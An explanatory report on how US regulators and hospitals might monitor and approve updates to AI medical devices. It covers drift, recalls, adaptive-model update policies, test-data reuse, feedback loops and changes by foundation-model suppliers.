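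Hospitals are wary of taking on this work. The American Hospital Association answered the FDA's request in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organizations. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the association asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome" and pointed out that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technology for it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, October 2026) reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

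The FDA hasn't settled who should do the monitoring. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the agency asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Even if the manufacturer is legally responsible, it and the hospital would presumably have to negotiate in their contract who pays for the hospital's staff time.

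### What recalls can and can't show

Recalls are the most accessible public record of AI device failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

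The early timing of the recalls suggests faults present at launch more than slow drift, but the data can't establish either explanation. A "measurement error" could come from a programming mistake, a faulty sensor or a model that no longer suits its patients. Some AI devices are whole scanners, so a recall may not involve the model.

The absence of a recall does not show that the other 890 devices have stayed accurate, either. Somebody has to notice a problem before a company can recall a product, and a hospital is unlikely to notice that its software now misses 15 cases in 100 instead of 10. A fall in prevalence might never lead to a recall, since the software would still be working as designed.

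### Whether monitoring can replace review before sale

If testing before sale can't anticipate drift, perhaps regulators should require less of that testing and more monitoring afterwards. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading medical scans, petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. The exemption would apply only if the maker already had a clearance for the same type of product and would monitor the new one after sale. US law allows such an exemption only where the FDA finds that a 510(k) isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The agency denied the petition in April 2026.

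In a discussion paper four months later, the FDA itself asked the broader question of whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at authorization, with "greater reliance on postmarket monitoring". The monitoring could include repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA did not address whether it has the legal power to do this. Lenz thinks it may need new powers to carry out its ideas for control after sale. She points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

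Innolitics, a consultancy with a commercial interest in helping companies get devices authorized, strongly supports relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It also argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted and gives the FDA more evidence at lower cost. The firm had earlier proposed comparing a device's outputs every night with automatically labeled synthetic cases made to resemble each site's patients.

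The argument is right about the limits of a single study, but the proposed methods detect different things. Repeating a fixed benchmark can reveal that a model has changed but not that the patients have, because a locked model with repeatable outputs will score the same on the same test cases every year. Synthetic cases help only if somebody keeps updating them to match the real patients, which requires fresh data from the hospital.

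As the sample sizes above show, weakening the first test makes a later decline harder to detect, because the device's original accuracy is less certain. A maker could avoid this by testing against a fixed minimum instead of the original result, but it would still need the confirmed cases. A retrospective test before sale can also catch a failure without harming anyone, whereas monitoring detects it only after patients have been exposed. Accepting a weaker first test in exchange for monitoring therefore looks most reasonable for common conditions with quick, reliable diagnoses, and least reasonable for rare ones.

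*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers before and after sale sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for requirements, including controls after sale, to increase gradually with a device's risk. Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged the FDA in 2026 to be "far more cautious" about relying on real-world evidence in place of higher-quality studies. Its comment was about medical devices in general, but the concern applies directly to diagnoses collected in routine care. Owens welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose, which is a reason to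 strengthen them whether or not the agency relaxes review.

There is little experience with generative devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Innolitics classifies an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as having a language model function, but says the product follows a fixed protocol underneath the conversation. The FDA has also started a pilot program, TEMPO, that exempts companies from needing authorization before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

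## What it takes to test a model that keeps changing

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, and a device that retrained itself wouldn't have to wait for its manufacturer to do it. But each retraining changes the weights, and test results for the old weights don't necessarily apply to the new ones.

### The case for unlocking and the case against

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) named this the "update problem", which is whether a regulator that has found a product safe and effective should authorize only the version it reviewed or also later versions. They argued that much of the benefit of machine learning comes from its capacity to evolve. They also thought that the choice between locked and adaptive missed the main risks, which come from changing patients and data and from models that treat similar patients differently. Locked models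 have these risks too, so the researchers wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. This is a stronger argument against relying on a single review than for letting models learn freely. In comments quoted in Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*, they warned that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates" could cause serious mistakes.

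Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, objected that a full reassessment generally takes many months. That delay is a minor problem for a model retrained occasionally but a major one for a model that learns in near real time. Several of the researchers worked for health technology companies, which would benefit from faster updates. One of their examples was Epic's sepsis model, developed on data from 2013 to 2015, which an outside evaluation had found poor at identifying the onset of sepsis. They thought periodic updates would have made it much safer, but that argument supports yearly retraining as much as learning in use. They backed the FDA's idea of agreeing on limits to changes in advance, provided that the regulator is sufficiently involved in overseeing data from real use.

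The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2019) objected that the FDA's framework treated both locked and continuously learning software as if it changed through periodic, intentional updates. Its members knew of many products meant to adapt constantly to live data. AMIA therefore asked for evaluations whether or not the maker had planned an update, for example once a year or after the device had processed a certain amount of data. It also wanted makers to compare a learning device with a "static historical control", and the FDA to review any device that had diverged too far from that control. In AMIA's own example, however, a diagnostic tool takes in new literature and patient records every day, and the manufacturer then revalidates the algorithm on the accumulated data.

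Commercial motives are another reason for caution. Drug companies have used changes of no medical value to extend patents, sell "improved" products and make comparison harder for competitors, as Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

### How a model can pass every test and still get worse

Suppose each new version of the self-training X-ray model must have a sensitivity within 3 points of the previous version's. Five updates that each lose 2 points would all stay within the margin, but together they would lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep, and it can happen in those trials when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

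Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a useless update will pass by chance. Consider a model that retrains itself every night, with each update tested on new cases. If the test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless update as an improvement, then over ten nights of useless updates, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Comparing each update with the original device, as in the FDA's guidance on change plans, prevents the five-step decline but still allows later improvements to be lost. If sensitivity rose from 90% to 96% and then fell to 89%, the device would have lost 7 points but would still be within 2 points of the original.

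### Policies for approving a stream of updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated automatic policies for updating a model. At each time step, a maker proposes a new model and the policy determines whether it replaces the current one. A new model is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is more than 5 points below a reference model's, and at least one is higher. The "baseline" policy uses the first model as its reference, and the "reset" policy uses the latest accepted one. Neither policy limits the number of mistakes over a long series of tests.

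Their stricter policy, BAC (for "bad approval count"), does set a limit:

1. The maker proposes a candidate, and the policy gives its test a share of an error budget. The budget allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. Spread evenly, that is little more than 1% per candidate, compared with 5% under the simpler policies.
2. The policy tests the candidate on newly collected cases, with several looks at the data up to a maximum wait.
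3. It compares the candidate with the oldest accepted model first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure.
4. A candidate that passes every comparison replaces the current model. The policy drops any candidate that has not passed by the end of the wait.
5. When the test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again.

A variant also enlarges the budget whenever a new model proves better than an earlier benchmark, but it performed much like BAC in most simulations. The table gives average sensitivities from 50 runs of each of three simulations. In one, the proposals slowly got worse, losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other in alternation. In another, they improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. In the third, the maker kept retraining the same type of model on a growing dataset.

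| Policy | Reference for a new model | Worsening proposals, final | Rising and falling proposals, final | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None; rejects all updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | None; accepts all updates | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | First model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | Latest accepted model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
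| BAC | Every accepted model | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The reset policy lost about 7 points to bio-creep when the proposals slowly worsened, and the baseline policy lost much of its progress when their quality rose and fell. BAC did well in both cases but was slow to approve good models. With growing data it ended at about 95%, almost level with the blind policy, but its average over the run was nearly 10 points lower because of the delay.

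These results assume that the patient population stays the same and that the monitoring data represent it and include correct diagnoses. In a further simulation, time trends kept changing which of two models was better. BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged original model. This is a serious weakness, since drift is a main reason to update. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that can handle such shifts.

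The policies also never go back to an older model, and they can't control errors indefinitely without delaying many good updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore suggest that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### Reusing the same test cases

Fresh test cases are expensive, so a maker may want to test every update on the same ones. Suppose the X-ray company has 400 confirmed pneumonia films and trains 20 new models, each with a true sensitivity of 90%. Measured sensitivity would vary by about 1.5 points from model to model by chance. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 93%, and if the company released that model, it would report an improvement that didn't exist. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the actual overstatement would be smaller, but it would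 grow as the developers used each result to guide the next attempt.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a group that included FDA staff, studied a procedure that tells the developer only whether an update passed. Even this reveals something about the test data, because the developer will propose different updates after a pass and after a failure. Ten updates in a row could therefore involve any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among them, which leaves about 1 in 20,000 for each and would reject most good updates. Feng and colleagues instead passed the error allowance of each approved update on to later ones and accounted for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, this controlled bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier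 methods. The drawback is that developers whose update fails don't learn by how much, or on which patients.

### Forgetting, and models that diverge between hospitals

Training on new cases adjusts the same weights that hold what the model learned from old ones. If the new data lacks some type of patient, the model may lose its ability to assess such patients, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that keeps training on a hospital's X-rays might get worse at reading children's films if the children's ward closed for a year. A test on that year's patients would not show the loss, so the maker would also need to test the model on a permanent set of older and rarer cases.

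In a Toronto study of drift detection, Subasri and colleagues also tested ways of updating the model. They found that longer training led to forgetting, and that the more they tuned a model on data from community hospitals, the worse it performed at academic ones. Good results for a locally trained model may therefore be a poor guide to its performance at a different type of hospital.

Local learning also leaves fewer cases for testing each version of a model. If a hospital sees one confirmed pneumonia case a day and its model retrains every month, each version will process only about 30 cases before the next one replaces it, far fewer than the 316 needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Hospitals whose models have diverged can't make up the shortfall by pooling their cases.

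### When the model's advice shapes its training data

Retraining makes matters worse when successful treatment has made correct warnings look false, as with the intensive care alarm software. Suppose the software correctly predicts that 50 patients will become unstable without treatment, and treatment prevents 30 of them from doing so. A model retrained on those records would learn that only 40% of such patients become unstable. If the alarm sounds only when the predicted risk is above 50%, the next similar patient would get no warning and perhaps no early treatment.

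The opposite can also happen. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%. The patient dies without it, as do others like them. The retrained model then puts such patients' chances at 0%, although some might have survived with ECMO.

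Wrong diagnoses can enter the data as well. A doctor who trusts a false flag from the X-ray product may record pneumonia, and the film then counts as a confirmed case in the next round of training. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated feedback loops using real intensive care records and found that the rate of false alarms rose. They also found that models updated step by step on new data were more vulnerable than models refitted on all the data, which is evidence against continuous learning in particular, though it comes from a simulation. The AUC, a common overall measure of accuracy that scores how well a model ranks patients by risk, was a misleading measure of the damage.

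Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that developers could leave out of retraining any outcome that the model may have influenced. But these outcomes often come from high-risk patients, whose data are the most needed for retraining. Monitoring has a similar problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues explain that checking a model only on untreated patients can cause false alarms about its performance, because the model rated most of those patients low-risk. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that researchers there and at Mount Sinai found that acting on one model's predictions can also harm other models.

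### Experiments on how often to update

The most detailed recent comparison comes from an Australian children's hospital. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used data from 409,307 emergency visits to replay five years of forecasts of how many children would need a bed. They compared a fixed model with nine retraining schedules. The table shows how far off the forecasts were. For scale, the hospital admitted about 38 children a day on average.

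| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 3.7 |
| Every six months | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 4.1 |
| Never | 7.7 |

By 2024 the fixed model was wrong by 10.6 beds a day and the model retrained weekly by 1.8. Even so, the fixed model had lost only a little of its ability to rank children by their chance of admission. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and needed a quarter of the computing. Retraining every six months worked slightly better than every three, so the timing of an update relative to a shift may matter as well as the frequency.

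The study is good evidence that a fixed model can deteriorate badly and that updating it in monthly batches can prevent this. It is less relevant to diagnostic devices, because a hospital soon knows whether it admitted a child, and bed forecasts are less likely than treatment advice to change the outcome they predict. The study also didn't include a version that learned from each patient as they arrived.

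*Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* tested three versions of a model on patients from 2023: the original, one retrained from scratch with the 2022 data added, and one updated incrementally by training the original further on the 2022 data alone. All three performed similarly, probably because resistance rates had barely changed.

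Updating a model on too little data can be worse than leaving it unchanged. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, refitting the score on 250 new responses lowered its AUC by about 0.04, because a typical sample of that size contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts.

A maker could instead update only when monitoring detects a problem. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a six-year test of this approach on a model that predicts kidney injury. One full retraining and two smaller corrections gave well-calibrated risks, while the original model overestimated them. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updates triggered by drift worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and better than a locked model during the pandemic. This ranking deserves more weight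 than the gain they reported over the locked model, 0.44 in AUC. A gain that large is hard to believe because the maximum AUC is 1, so the locked model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to hold each update until it passes a test on fresh cases. Until then, patients stay on the old version, which is harmless if that version still works well but harmful if drift has already worsened its performance.

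During the wait, the maker can run the new version silently, scoring every film with it but showing doctors only the old version's results. Doctors then can't act on a bad update, and the new version's advice can't affect the outcomes used to judge it. But the old version's advice can still affect those outcomes, and a silent trial doesn't show how doctors would respond to the new version. The trial also takes time. Suppose only the old version is right in 6% of pneumonia cases and only the new one is right in 1%. The maker would need about 220 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take about seven months at one case a day.

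Limits on how much a model can change work faster because they don't require diagnoses. The X-ray company could block any update that alters the flag on more than, say, 2% of a fixed set of films. It should compare each update with a frozen version, like AMIA's historical control, because small changes could add up if each update were compared only with the latest version. But such a limit can block good changes as well as bad ones, and in early 2020 it might have blocked an update that taught the model to recognize COVID-19.

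Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, limits the harm from a bad update that gets through. It requires the maker to store every version and record which one each hospital is running. It also works only after somebody has noticed the problem, and by then the earlier version may no longer suit the patients.

Hospitals could test whether a changing model helps patients by randomly assigning some wards to use it and others not to. Balcarcel and colleagues favor such trials where feasible but note that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

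### When a supplier changes the model

All of these safeguards depend on the maker controlling when the model changes. A maker that builds a device on another company's foundation model may not have that control, which is why the FDA asked in August 2026 how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates. Covington reports that the agency also raised the idea of voluntary master files. A supplier would send the FDA information about its model, and device makers could refer to it in their own submissions with the supplier's permission. This could spare each maker from obtaining and submitting the same information, but a file describes a model at one point in time and doesn't show later changes.

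A maker could look for changes by sending the supplier's model the same 1,000 test cases every night. The maker already knows the right answers, so it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. If the device normally gets 90% right, random variation in its output would move the score by about one point at most on a typical night. A fall to 85% would be obvious the next morning, while a fall to 89% might take a week or more to confirm. But patients would already be using the changed model, and the test would miss any change that affected only cases unlike the 1,000. The maker would also have to make sure the supplier didn't train on the test cases.

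A contract could prevent unannounced changes by giving the maker a fixed version and advance notice of its replacement. The maker could then hold the new version back from use while running it silently, as it would with its own updates. But if the supplier withdraws the old version before that testing is finished, the maker has to either use a model it hasn't finished testing or take the device out of use.
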